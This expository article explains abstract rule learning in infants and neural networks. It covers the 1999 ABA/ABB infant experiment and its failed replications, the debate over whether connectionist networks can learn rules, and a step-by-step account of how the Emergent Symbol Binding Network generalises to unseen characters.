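# Learning abstract rules from few examples and applying them to new entities: symbol-like representations in neural networks

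## Rules, entities and the dispute over whether neural networks can learn rules

Abstract rule learning is the ability to learn a pattern from a few examples and apply it to new items. A person who hears "ga ti ga" and "li na li" notices that the third syllable repeats the first, and recognises the same pattern in "wo fe wo" even though those syllables are new. Psychologists have studied this ability in infants, adults and animals. In computer science it became a test for artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of numerical connections and contain no explicit rules. Researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether such networks can learn rules of this kind, and whether they need something like symbols to do so. Much of the argument goes back to an experiment on babies.

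### The infant experiment

Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) played synthetic speech to infants of about seven months. Each infant heard sixteen three-syllable "sentences", three times each, over about two minutes. One group heard only the pattern ABA ("ga ti ga", "li na li"), and the other heard only ABB ("ga ti ti", "li na na"). Twelve test trials followed, all with new syllables: "wo fe wo" and "de ko de" (ABA), and "wo fe fe" and "de ko ko" (ABB).

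The experiment used looking time to measure how long infants listened. On each trial, a light flashed at one side of the booth. Once the infant turned towards it, a speaker behind the light repeated one test sentence until the infant had looked away for two seconds or fifteen seconds had passed. Infants often attend longer to what is new, so a difference in looking time would show that the infants could tell the patterns apart. On average, they looked for 9.0 seconds when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard and for 6.3 seconds when it followed that pattern. Fifteen of the sixteen infants looked longer when the sentence broke the pattern.

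Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. In the first experiment, the order of voiced and unvoiced consonants in the test sentences partly matched the order in training, so infants could have followed the sounds and ignored the pattern. The second experiment used syllables that removed this overlap, and fifteen of sixteen infants again preferred the unfamiliar pattern, looking for an average of 7.35 seconds against 5.6 for the familiar one. Infants might also have listened for immediate repetition, which ABB contains and ABA lacks. The third experiment therefore compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a repetition, and all sixteen infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern (8.5 against 6.4 seconds). In all three experiments, infants could not have relied on statistics about which syllable tends to follow which, because they had not heard the test syllables in training.

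The result entered the textbooks, but it has not held up well. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants. They found many contradictory results, with infants learning mainly when the stimuli were meaningful to them. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the second experiment with the original syllables and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. Looking times were 6.60 seconds for the unfamiliar pattern and 6.52 seconds for the familiar one.

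Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, then tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories, using new syllables that suit many languages, and analysed data from 650 of them. They found no difference either. The data were about 30 times as probable without the effect as with it (a Bayes factor of about 30), but this figure depends on flat priors, which tend to favour the absence of an effect. The estimated difference in looking time is more informative. It was within about 3 per cent of zero, compared with more than 40 per cent in the first experiment of 1999.

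Looking times are a crude measure, and McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) warn in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that larger samples alone cannot remove the limits of infant methods. The null results therefore do not prove that seven-month-olds cannot learn the rule, but they do remove the best evidence that two minutes of syllables are enough to learn it. The question about networks still stands because it never depended on the learner's age, and adults can plainly see that "wo fe wo" follows the same pattern as "ga ti ga".

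### Roles, entities, binding and indirection

A rule is abstract when it states a relation between roles and leaves open what fills them. In the rule ABA, for example, the first item equals the third and differs from the second, whatever the items are. "First item" is a role, and an entity is the concrete thing that fills it, such as a syllable, an image or a word. Binding links a role to an entity for one problem. The link has to be temporary because the first item may be "ga" in one sentence and "li" in the next. Indirection means using one representation to refer to another and retrieve it.

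Suppose a club has a rule that the treasurer signs the cheques. Treasurer is a role, Maria, this year's treasurer, is an entity, and her election binds her to the role. The bank uses indirection when it addresses a letter to "The Treasurer", because the letter reaches whoever holds the post even if the bank doesn't know that person's name. When Ahmed takes over next year, the same rule will apply to him without being rewritten.

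A programmer would write ABA as a function, `is_aba(first, second, third)`, which returns `first == third and first != second`. The three names in brackets are roles. The call `is_aba("wo", "fe", "wo")` binds them to entities. Inside the function, the name `first` works by indirection, since the computer follows it to the place in memory where "wo" is. The function's code doesn't contain "wo", so it works just as well for new strings. It only has to fetch what a role refers to and compare two fetched things. Marcus and colleagues similarly observed that to recognise repetition, a system must store the first element and compare the second with it, and that most network models of language at the time had no machinery for this.

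### Marcus's claim

A neural network receives its input as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a fully connected network, every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. Training consists of presenting examples, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

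A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector forward from each step to the next, which gives it a memory. In the simple recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, a context layer stores the previous activity of the hidden layer, which sits between input and output. *Productivity & Rules*, a set of UC Irvine lecture notes, describes an early version with 26 input and 26 output units that learned to predict the next word in sentences from a toy grammar of 23 words.

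Marcus and colleagues tried such a network on their syllables and it could not tell the two kinds of test sentence apart. The reason lies in the arithmetic of training. In the usual method the change to the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* is

Δw<sub>ij</sub> = −η · x<sub>i</sub> · δ<sub>j</sub>

where x<sub>i</sub> is the activity of the sending unit, δ<sub>j</sub> the error signal at the receiving unit and η a small constant that sets the step size. If each syllable has an input unit of its own, the unit for "wo" stays at zero throughout training. Every change to its outgoing weights is then zero as well, and at test those weights still have their random starting values. Whatever the network learned about "ga" and "li" sits in other weights.

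Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), gives a simpler version of the problem. A network learns to copy four binary digits from the examples 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and then receives 1111. Most people would answer 1111, but a standard network tends to answer 1110. The last digit was 0 in every example, so the weights from the last input unit were never trained and the last output unit learned only to stay off. The network's answer is consistent with the data, since "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the four examples as well as "copy everything" does. People prefer the second rule because they treat the four positions as instances of one variable, but nothing in a network with separate weights for each position makes it do the same.

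If the input units stand for phonetic features instead of whole syllables, some transfer becomes possible, because a new syllable is a new combination of familiar features. Marcus and colleagues granted that a suitable simple recurrent network could have passed their first experiment this way, and they designed the later two experiments to rule this out. They also limited their criticism to the architectures then popular, and suggested that less well-known networks with explicit variables might do better. Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, nonetheless read Marcus and colleagues' paper as a claim about the inherent limits of a whole class of networks, and some researchers still make that claim. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), who promote their own memory design, argue in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* that adding parameters to a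 network with no operation over variables does not give it one.

### The replies of 1999

Mark Seidenberg and Elman trained a network, using correct answers as feedback, to sort syllable sequences by whether they fit the pattern, and it could then sort sequences of new syllables. Marcus objected that they had hidden the rule in the feedback, because producing the correct answers requires a rule: for all syllables x and y, output 1 if x equals y and 0 otherwise. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’*, answered that feedback does not turn a network into a rule. Their network used degrees of similarity between stimuli, which rules by definition do not use.

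Elman also argued from his own simulation that simple recurrent networks generalise to new syllables as the infants had. In *Generalization In Simple Recurrent Networks*, Vilcu and Hadley examined this simulation and disputed his conclusions. Altmann and Dienes (1999) defended a different model, an enlarged simple recurrent network that models how people who know one artificial language learn a second with the same structure more quickly. Marcus and colleagues had already rejected that model as an account of their data because it needs examples of correct sentences in the second language, which the infants did not have.

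In the same journal issue as Seidenberg and Elman, Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin reported giving the infant stimuli to an existing network that had learned to find word boundaries in speech to children. The network's internal activity differed between consistent and inconsistent sentences, and it segmented the inconsistent ones slightly better (80 against 75 per cent), which in their view would make those sentences stand out to an infant. Marcus objected that the test contained only four distinct sentences, and that one can nearly always draw a line between two pairs of points in a space of 80 dimensions. He added that the original recordings had pauses between the syllables, which left little to segment, and that nobody had shown that the five-point difference was more than chance.

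### What would count as success

In much of this exchange, the two sides were addressing different questions. Seidenberg and Elman wanted to show that the stimuli contain enough statistical information to produce the infants' behaviour, and explicitly did not offer their model as an account of how infants acquire it. Elman's *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* argued that most human behaviour lies between a list of stored cases and a fully general rule. On that view, a network that generalises well to similar items and poorly to dissimilar ones may be the better model of a person.

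Under Marcus's stricter standard, the relation had to hold for any item, and its generality had to come from the learner rather than from a teacher already applying the rule or an encoding that happened to make new syllables resemble old ones. Christiansen and Curtin reported a difference in the network's internal activity, but Marcus replied that even if the difference was real, the important thing was to show that the network's internal representations help to cause its behaviour. Researchers now run tests of that kind on language models by altering internal activity and recording how the answer changes.

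Marcus was right on the narrow point that a weight with no training signal does not encode a rule. But this does not mean that engineers must build variables into a network by hand. Training might produce something that serves the same function, provided the architecture has operations for comparing and retrieving. The simple recurrent network had no separate operation for either.

### Comparing and retrieving with vectors

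Later networks do have such operations. An encoder is the part of a network that turns a raw input, say an image, into a vector. Two vectors can then be compared through their inner product, which multiplies them number by number and adds the results:

a · b = a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>b<sub>n</sub>

The inner product of two vectors of equal magnitude is largest when they are identical, so it can be used to measure similarity. The softmax function turns a list of these similarity scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. For example, scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of roughly 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045.

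Attention combines the two. For the item it is working on, the network computes a vector called a query, and for every item it can look back on it computes two more, a key and a value. The inner product of the query with each key gives a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

output = Σ<sub>i</sub> softmax(q · k)<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>

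If one key matches the query far better than the rest, the output is almost exactly that key's value. The network has used one vector to find another, much as a program uses a pointer to find data. The calculation is the same whichever entity the vectors encode, but it is useful for a new entity only if the encoder gives that entity a sensible vector.

A transformer is a network that stacks many layers of attention, each followed by a small fully connected network. Most current language models are transformers trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in very large amounts of text. Other designs separate information about entities from information about roles more fully by giving each its own stream.

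### Two meanings of "few examples"

"Learning from few examples" can mean training a network from random weights on only a handful of examples. It can also mean giving a few examples to a network that has already trained on vast amounts of data. A user puts the examples in the prompt, the text the network receives as input, and the network has to work out the pattern from the prompt while its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.

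Learning a pattern from few examples is easy to confuse with learning from little data overall, but the two support quite different conclusions. A language model that continues an ABA pattern after two examples may have learned to handle repetition from billions of sentences in its training data. Similarly, an "unseen" token may be new only to the pattern in the prompt and have appeared thousands of times in training, in which case the argument about untrained weights does not apply to it.

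The infants in the 1999 study heard 48 sentences in two minutes, but they had already been hearing speech for seven months. Christiansen and Curtin relied on this earlier exposure when they gave the syllables to a network already trained on speech. The infants had more prior experience than a network that starts from random weights, but they had heard far fewer words than a language model has read.

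## How rule learning on unseen entities is tested

Researchers can control a network's prior experience most easily by training it from random weights on data they choose. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) did this in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, using 100 small pictures, each of a different Unicode character (a letter or sign from the standard set that computers use for text). They kept some of the characters out of training and tested only on those. They compared a new network that has separate entity and rule streams with several standard networks on four tasks.

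### Four tasks with pictures

In every task, the network receives the pictures of a problem one at a time, each a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels. The same encoder turns each picture into a vector independently, and the rest of the network processes the vectors in order and answers at the end.

**Same/different** uses two pictures. For "star, star" the right answer is "same", and for "star, moon" it is "different".

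**Relational match-to-sample** uses six pictures, a source pair followed by two target pairs. The network has to choose the target pair that shows the same relation as the source. If the source is "star, star" and the targets are "moon, key" and "leaf, leaf", the answer is "leaf, leaf", even though it shares no pictures with the source. With the same targets, if the source is "star, drop", the answer is "moon, key".

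**Distribution-of-three** is a simplified form of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the rule behind a grid of figures and choose the missing one. The grid has two rows of three, and both rows contain the same three characters in any order. If the top row is "star, moon, key" and the bottom row starts with "key, star", the missing character is the moon. The network receives the five filled cells and then four options, which are the three characters from the top row and one other, in random order. It must answer with the position of the correct option.

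**Identity rules** has the same layout but uses the patterns from the infant experiment, ABA and ABB, plus AAA. If the top row is "star, moon, star" and the bottom row begins "key, leaf", the answer is the key. If the top row is "star, moon, moon", the answer for the same bottom row is the leaf, so the network can't answer from the bottom row alone.

In all four tasks, the network chooses between two or four fixed answers and never has to name or draw a character. This avoids one obstacle in Marcus's copying example, where the last output unit had learned only to stay off. In *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) also used a version of distribution-of-three in which the network had to produce the missing character, which they considered the stronger test.

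### Held-out characters and the size of the training set

Webb and colleagues keep *m* of the 100 characters out of training. They set *m* to 0, 50, 85 or 95, and also to 98 for same/different, which needs only two characters. When *m* is 0, training and test use the same characters in different arrangements. At every other setting, the test problems use only held-out characters. The encoder also starts from random weights, so no part of the network has processed those characters before.

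| Task | Pictures per problem | Characters in training at the hardest setting | Training problems | Passes through them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 2 | 2 (*m* = 98) | 4 | 100 |
| Relational match-to-sample | 6 | 5 (*m* = 95) | 480 | 200 |
| Distribution-of-three | 9 | 5 (*m* = 95) | 360 | 150 |
| Identity rules | 9 | 5 (*m* = 95) | 8,640 | 50 |

The 4 comes from a rule for balancing the two answers. With 100 characters there are 10,000 possible ordered pairs, and only 100 of them are "same", so a network that always answered "different" would be right 99 per cent of the time. Webb and colleagues prevented this by repeating "same" pairs until both answers were equally common. From *n* characters one can make *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of different characters, and an equal number of "same" pairs brings the total to

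2*n*(*n* − 1)

For two characters, the formula gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 problems: "star, star", "moon, moon", "star, moon" and "moon, star". None of them needs to be repeated. For five characters, the formula gives 40, the size of the training set at *m* = 95.

In distribution-of-three, there are 10 ways to choose three of the five characters and 6 ways to order them in each row, which gives 10 × 6 × 6 = 360 problems. The 480 problems in relational match-to-sample would result if no character could appear in more than one pair. With a "same" source, there are then 5 choices of character for the source, 4 for the matching target and 3 × 2 for the other target, and the targets can go in either order, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 240 problems. A "different" source gives another 240. This restriction would also prevent a network from choosing a target just because it shares a character with the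 source.

Identity rules appears to have far more data than distribution-of-three mostly because the problems are counted differently. It has 7,200 distinct problems, and Webb and colleagues repeated AAA problems to make the three patterns equally common, which brought the total to 8,640. These totals evidently count each of the 24 possible orders of the four options as a separate problem, whereas the 360 for distribution-of-three ignores the order. If order were ignored for identity rules too, the 8,640 would also come to 360.

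The network trains on few distinct problems and characters, but it goes through them many times. A hundred passes through 4 problems make 400 presentations, and 200 passes through 480 make 96,000. The network therefore gets far more practice on its problems than the infants in the 1999 study had on their sentences.

Raising *m* leaves the network fewer characters from which to learn the rule. The test characters are equally new at *m* = 50 and *m* = 95, since they are absent from training in both cases. In three of the tasks, the training set stays at 10,000 problems up to *m* = 85, so any change in accuracy over that range comes from the smaller variety of characters. At *m* = 95 the number of distinct arrangements also falls sharply, so a further drop in accuracy could have either cause. In the same/different task, the variety of characters and the number of problems fall together throughout,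 the latter from 18,810 at *m* = 0 to 4,900, 420, 40 and finally 4.

### Shortcuts and the problem of visual entropy

Because the test uses held-out characters and orders the options randomly, a network gains nothing by memorising which answer went with which picture or by preferring one position. Webb and colleagues also generated a new dataset for each training run so that the quirks of a single dataset could not determine the result. For some time, a different kind of shortcut misled psychologists who studied animals.

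The psychologist David Premack devised relational match-to-sample to test whether animals can compare relations. His chimpanzee Sarah, who had learned symbols for "same" and "different", succeeded, while chimpanzees without such training failed. Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001), in *Discriminating the Relation Between Relations*, then trained two baboons on displays of 16 pictures, either all the same or all different. The baboons learned to match the displays, even when the pictures were new. But they could have done this by matching displays according to how varied they were, without considering how any picture related to another.

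Psychologists measure this variety as entropy. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of the display that picture *k* takes up, then

H = −Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>

Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different pictures, each with a share of 1/16, have an entropy of 4. A pair has an entropy of 0 if the pictures match and only 1 if they differ. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find pairs much harder than large displays, even though "same" and "different" apply equally well to both. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017) recount in *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks* that pigeons and baboons successfully trained to tell 16 identical pictures from 16 different ones could also do it with 8 pictures but not with 2. Pigeons tended to respond "same" even to two different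 pictures. Wasserman, Fagot and Young report in *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)* that the baboons' responses to displays mixing repeated and unique pictures also depended strongly on how varied the display was.

Webb and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that using pairs prevents a network from exploiting entropy, because a "same" pair still has an entropy of 0 and a "different" pair an entropy of 1. Pairs make this difference hard to see for an animal with a coarse sense of variety, but a network does not necessarily have that weakness. Presenting the pictures separately is a better safeguard, because no single input then contains the variety of a pair. With only two items, measuring variety is the same as judging whether they differ, so the network must compare two vectors, as the task is supposed to require.

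Separating the two strategies requires larger displays that mix repeated and unique items. Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, showed eight baboons and eight people displays of four shapes. A display of the form AAAB has an entropy of 0.81, closer to AAAA (0) than to ABCD (2), so a subject judging by variety should match it with "same". Both species matched it with "different" more often than chance, as expected if "same" means that all the shapes are the same. But when the odd shape was at either end of the display, both species were at chance.

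These baboons are also evidence against Webb and colleagues' statement that only humans seem able to do the task with new items once entropy is ruled out. They had already passed a version with pairs. In Fagot and Thompson's *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons*, 6 of 29 baboons learned that version, and five of the six could then do it with new shapes. Hochmann and colleagues object that some of the animals that succeeded with pairs needed more than 35,000 training trials, which may have sharpened their sense of variety until they could tell an entropy of 0 from an entropy of 1.

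This objection is harder to apply to *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues, 2015), which tested two hooded crows. The crows had learned only to match items that looked alike or were equal in number. On the relational problems they received food whatever they chose, so they could not learn the answers from the test, but they chose correctly in about 78 per cent of cases in their first sessions. Human children don't succeed reliably with pairs until about the age of six. The task is a demanding test of comparing relations, but passing it does not require specifically human thought.

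Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, treat the entropy studies as a warning for machine learning. A test score is evidence of an ability only to the extent that the test can't be passed without that ability. They therefore argue that researchers should examine a network's internal representations as well as its answers.

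### Four ways for an entity to be new

"Unseen" can mean several things, and a network may handle one and fail at another. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, proposed a scale that runs from new combinations to new positions to entirely new items. It also helps to divide the new items by how much their encodings have in common with those of the items the network was trained on.

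The mildest novelty is **a new combination of known items**. A network trained on "ga ti ga" and "li na li" might be tested on "ga na ga", where every syllable has already appeared in the same place. The setting *m* = 0 tests little more than this. Sinha and colleagues point out that by the end of their network's training, every character had appeared, and most had appeared in every cell of the grid.

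The next kind of test puts **a known item in a new role**, such as a syllable that has appeared only in the middle and now comes first. The computing scientist Robert Hadley made this the criterion for what he called strong systematicity. Language benchmarks often test it. In one part of SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands, a network learns "run" only as a command on its own and must then carry out "run twice and jump". Vegner and colleagues found that many other benchmarks meant to test systematic generalisation require only new combinations.

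**An item absent from training but similar to training items** comes further along. The infant experiments and the picture tasks at *m* = 50 and above use such items. A held-out character is new, but its strokes and edges are like those in the training characters, and an encoder that has learned to handle some characters will usually give others a sensible vector. The number of training items matters too. Sinha and colleagues note that an earlier study used random lists of 50 numbers as its entities. With enough of these in training, a test item may be so close to familiar ones that the network can interpolate, giving an answer between those it has learned for the item's neighbours. Sinha and colleagues used images and sometimes only three or five training characters to make this less likely.

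The most extreme case is **an item with a wholly arbitrary encoding**, where nothing in the vector connects the new item with the old ones. One example is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place reserved for that entity and 0 everywhere else. With one-hot vectors, the weights from a held-out entity's input unit receive no training, as with the unit for "wo" in Marcus's argument. Sinha and colleagues tested one-hot vectors, but they first trained the encoder on all 100 entities, including the held-out ones, so only the part of the network that learned the rule had not seen them. In a further test, Webb and colleagues came closer to an arbitrary encoding by replacing the trained encoder with a random projection, which mixes the pixels using random weights. However, similar pictures tend to remain similar after such a projection. Template tasks, which fill the placeholders of a pattern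 with unseen symbols, are also close to this extreme.

Some studies fall between the last two cases. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020) gave new words random vectors that training never changed. These vectors contained no information about the words, but they came from the same range as the trained words' vectors, so they resembled inputs the network had seen in training. Niklasson and van Gelder argued that some similarity of this kind is necessary, because nobody can use the made-up word "zork" properly without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb. They trained a network on 126 logical inferences with the symbols *p*, *q* and *r*, then introduced *s* with a vector that marked it as a symbol for a proposition. The network got all 162 inferences containing *s* right.

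The scale ranks items by how new they are, which does not always match how difficult they are. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), a network's sentence vectors generalised worse to words seen in training only in a different context than to words never seen at all, whereas Niklasson and van Gelder expected a wholly new item to be harder than a known item in a new position. A network can learn during training that a known item belongs in one place, but it has not learned this about a new item.

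Researchers often cannot tell which kind of novelty a test of a language model involves, because they did not choose the training text. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found that the accuracy of pretrained models dropped sharply when the test used words absent from their pretraining, while models without pretraining did equally well with either set of words. Part of the pretrained models' original score therefore came from familiarity with words that were supposed to be new.

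## How a network with separate entity and rule streams works

Webb and colleagues designed the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) for the picture tasks. The part that learns the rule receives only the results of comparing entity vectors with one another, never the vectors themselves, so it can't learn to depend on what any particular character looks like.

### Two streams and a memory with two columns

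The entity stream is an encoder that turns each picture into an entity vector of 128 numbers. It has three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, and two fully connected layers. Each character exists as only one image, so the encoder always gives a star the same output, wherever it appears in the problem. This would not hold for handwritten digits or photographs, which Sinha and colleagues suggest as a further test.

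The rule stream, called the controller, is a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 512 units. An LSTM is a recurrent network with internal gates that regulate what it keeps from one step to the next. At every step, the controller produces a role vector of 256 numbers, a gate value between 0 and 1, and an answer, though only the answer at the final step counts.

The two streams meet only in an external memory, a table with two columns that is empty at the start of each problem. At each step the network adds a row, with the controller's role vector in one column and the encoder's entity vector in the other. The shared row binds the role to the entity. The network never changes or deletes a row during a problem, so after nine pictures the table has nine rows.

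The literature uses conflicting names for the two columns. The original paper calls the role vectors "keys" and the entity vectors "values". A later review from the same group, *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023), swaps the two words to match their use in attention. In the review, the query is the current entity vector, the keys are the stored entity vectors and the values are the role vectors.

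### One time step

At step *t* the encoder turns the picture x<sub>t</sub> into an entity vector:

z<sub>t</sub> = encoder(x<sub>t</sub>)

The network also rescales the entity vectors over the items of the problem (temporal context normalisation) before it uses them.

The controller does not wait for the new picture. It takes its own previous state h<sub>t−1</sub> and whatever the network retrieved from memory at the previous step, u<sub>t−1</sub>, and computes a new state, a role vector r<sub>t</sub>, a gate value g<sub>t</sub> and a provisional answer y<sub>t</sub>:

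h<sub>t</sub>, r<sub>t</sub>, g<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub> = controller(h<sub>t−1</sub>, u<sub>t−1</sub>)

At the start, both h<sub>0</sub> and u<sub>0</sub> consist of zeros.

Next, the network compares the current entity vector with every entity vector in memory by taking inner products:

s<sub>i</sub> = z<sub>i</sub> · z<sub>t</sub>, for i = 1, …, t − 1

It uses these scores twice. Softmax turns them into weights, and the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns each score into a confidence value:

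w<sub>i</sub> = exp(s<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub>)

c<sub>i</sub> = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γs<sub>i</sub> + β)))

Here γ and β are learned numbers that start at 1 and 0. A weight measures how well a stored entity matches relative to the others in memory, while a confidence value measures the match in absolute terms.

The network then attaches each confidence value to the role vector in the same row, adds up the rows according to their weights, and multiplies the sum by the gate:

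u<sub>t</sub> = g<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> [r<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>]

The result has 257 numbers, 256 for the role and one for the confidence. A gate value near 0 stops nearly all of it from reaching the controller. This could be useful in the first row of distribution-of-three, where the characters always differ and memory contains nothing useful to retrieve. At the first step memory is empty, so u<sub>1</sub> is again all zeros.

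Finally, the network writes r<sub>t</sub> and z<sub>t</sub> into a new row. The controller receives u<sub>t</sub> at the next step. After the last picture, it gets one extra step without a picture so that it can process the last retrieval before answering.

Because the controller computes r<sub>t</sub> before the network has compared the current picture with anything, a role vector never depends on the entity in its own row. The first two role vectors do not depend on any picture, because the controller has received only zeros by then, so after training they are the same in every problem. *Symbolic Binding in Neural Networks through Factorized Memory Systems* (Daigavane, Khurana and colleagues, 2022) explains the network clearly, but it has the controller process the current retrieval before writing and describes this order as equivalent. The two orders are not quite equivalent, because processing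 the retrieval first could make the second role vector vary with whether the second picture matched the first.

### ABA and ABB by hand

Suppose that identical characters have an inner product of 4 and different characters an inner product of 0, that the gate is fully open (g = 1), and that γ and β still have their starting values. When memory holds one match and one mismatch, the weight of the match is

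exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(0)) = 54.6 / 55.6 ≈ 0.98

and the mismatch gets the remaining 0.02. The table follows the two patterns through their three items.

| Item | ABA: star, moon, star | ABB: star, moon, moon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory is empty; retrieves zeros | Memory is empty; retrieves zeros |
| 2 | Score 0, weight 1; retrieves r<sub>1</sub> with confidence 0.50 | Score 0, weight 1; retrieves r<sub>1</sub> with confidence 0.50 |
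| 3 | Scores 4 and 0, weights 0.98 and 0.02; retrieves 0.98r<sub>1</sub> + 0.02r<sub>2</sub> with confidence 0.97 | Scores 0 and 4, weights 0.02 and 0.98; retrieves 0.02r<sub>1</sub> + 0.98r<sub>2</sub> with confidence 0.97 |

The controller receives the same input for both patterns up to the second item. The third item retrieves almost exactly the first role vector in ABA and the second in ABB. If the role vectors had only two numbers, say r<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) and r<sub>2</sub> = (0, 1), the controller would receive (0.98, 0.02) for ABA and (0.02, 0.98) for ABB, each followed by the confidence value. A small network can easily tell these inputs apart.

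In AAA, the third item matches both stored items equally. Both scores are 4, so both weights are 0.5 and the network retrieves an even mixture of r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>. Three different items, ABC, produce the same mixture, because two scores of 0 also give weights of 0.5. Only the confidence differs, at 0.98 for AAA and 0.50 for ABC.

The same operations are enough for a complete identity-rules problem. Suppose the top row is "star, moon, star", the bottom row begins "key, leaf", and the options are "moon, leaf, key, drop". The key is in row 4 of memory and the leaf in row 5. When the options arrive, the key retrieves mostly r<sub>4</sub> and the leaf mostly r<sub>5</sub>. The controller could therefore learn to choose the option that retrieves r<sub>4</sub> after an ABA row and the one that retrieves r<sub>5</sub> after an ABB row. It could also identify the answer before the options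 arrive. By the time it produces r<sub>4</sub>, it has already received the retrieval that distinguishes ABA from ABB, so it could write a role vector meaning roughly "this is the answer" beside the key for ABA or beside the leaf for ABB. The formulas allow both solutions, so we would have to inspect a trained network to find out which one it has learned.

Retrieval becomes less precise as memory fills up. When the key appears among the options, memory contains one match and six mismatches, and the weight of the match falls from 0.98 to 0.90. The encoder can correct this by learning to produce larger scores for matches. With an inner product of 8, the weight would be 0.998.

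### Same or different with one stored item

In the same/different task, memory has only one row when the second picture arrives. The softmax weight of that row is

exp(s<sub>1</sub>) / exp(s<sub>1</sub>) = 1

whatever the score. The network retrieves r<sub>1</sub> for "star, star" and also for "star, moon", so the role vector tells the controller nothing about whether the pictures match. Only the confidence value can do that. At the starting settings it is 0.98 for a match and 0.50 for a mismatch, and training can widen the gap. With γ = 2 and β = −4, for example, it would be 0.98 against 0.02.

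When Webb and colleagues removed the confidence values, the network failed at this task. They attribute the problem partly to starting with an empty memory. An animal or a machine that has been running for some time has other things stored, so an unfamiliar picture would retrieve a blend of weakly matching memories, which indicates that the picture is new. They obtained the same effect without confidence values by starting every problem with one learned row in memory. A second picture that matches the first then retrieves mainly r<sub>1</sub>, while one that doesn't match can retrieve a different mixture.

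### Why the rule carries over to new entities

Suppose "key, leaf, key" replaces "star, moon, star", and the new characters also have inner products of 4 with themselves and 0 with each other. The controller starts from the same zeros, so it produces the same first role vector and gate value. The scores at the second item are the same, so the weights, the confidence and the retrieved vector are too. The controller then reaches the same state and produces the same next role vector. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the controller's inputs, states and final answer are identical for the two problems. Two problems of any length get the same answer from the network if they have the same table of inner products, even if they have no entity in common.

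Marcus's argument about untrained weights therefore does not apply to the ESBN's controller. It has no connections specific to particular entities, so a new entity cannot make it rely on untrained connections.

Even with separate streams, the rule is guaranteed to carry over to new characters only if the encoder gives them suitable inner products, and nothing in the design ensures that it will. If the encoder gave the key and the leaf nearly the same vector, with scores of 4 for a match and 3.8 for a mismatch, the weights at the third item would be 0.55 and 0.45, and the controller would receive nearly the same mixture as for AAA. Vectors of unequal length cause a different error. If A is (1, 0) and B is (3, 1), then A has an inner product of 1 with itself but 3 with B, so the third item of ABA would mostly retrieve the second role vector, as though the pattern were ABB. Temporal context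 normalisation reduces this risk.

### How the two streams learn together

The only feedback in training is the correct answer to each problem, with no labels for roles such as "first item". Every operation in the algorithm is smooth, so backpropagation, the usual method of tracing an error backwards through a network, can calculate how a small change to any weight would alter the error.

From a retrieved vector, the error signal takes two routes. One runs through the stored role vectors to the controller at the steps when it produced them. This route trains the controller to write role vectors that will be useful when something retrieves them later. The other runs through the weights and confidence values to the scores, and from there to the encoder. Two derivatives describe how it works:

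∂w<sub>i</sub>/∂s<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub>(1 − w<sub>i</sub>)

∂s<sub>i</sub>/∂z<sub>t</sub> = z<sub>i</sub>

According to the second of these derivatives, moving each of two entity vectors in the direction of the other raises the score between them, and moving each in the opposite direction lowers it. The encoder therefore learns to give characters vectors whose comparisons help the controller answer correctly, rather than learning to name the characters. According to the first, this training signal is strongest when the network is undecided. The derivative is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 and only about 0.018 for a weight of 0.98. With a single row in memory, the weight is 1 and the derivative is 0, so in the same/different task the confidence value is also the encoder's only source of training.

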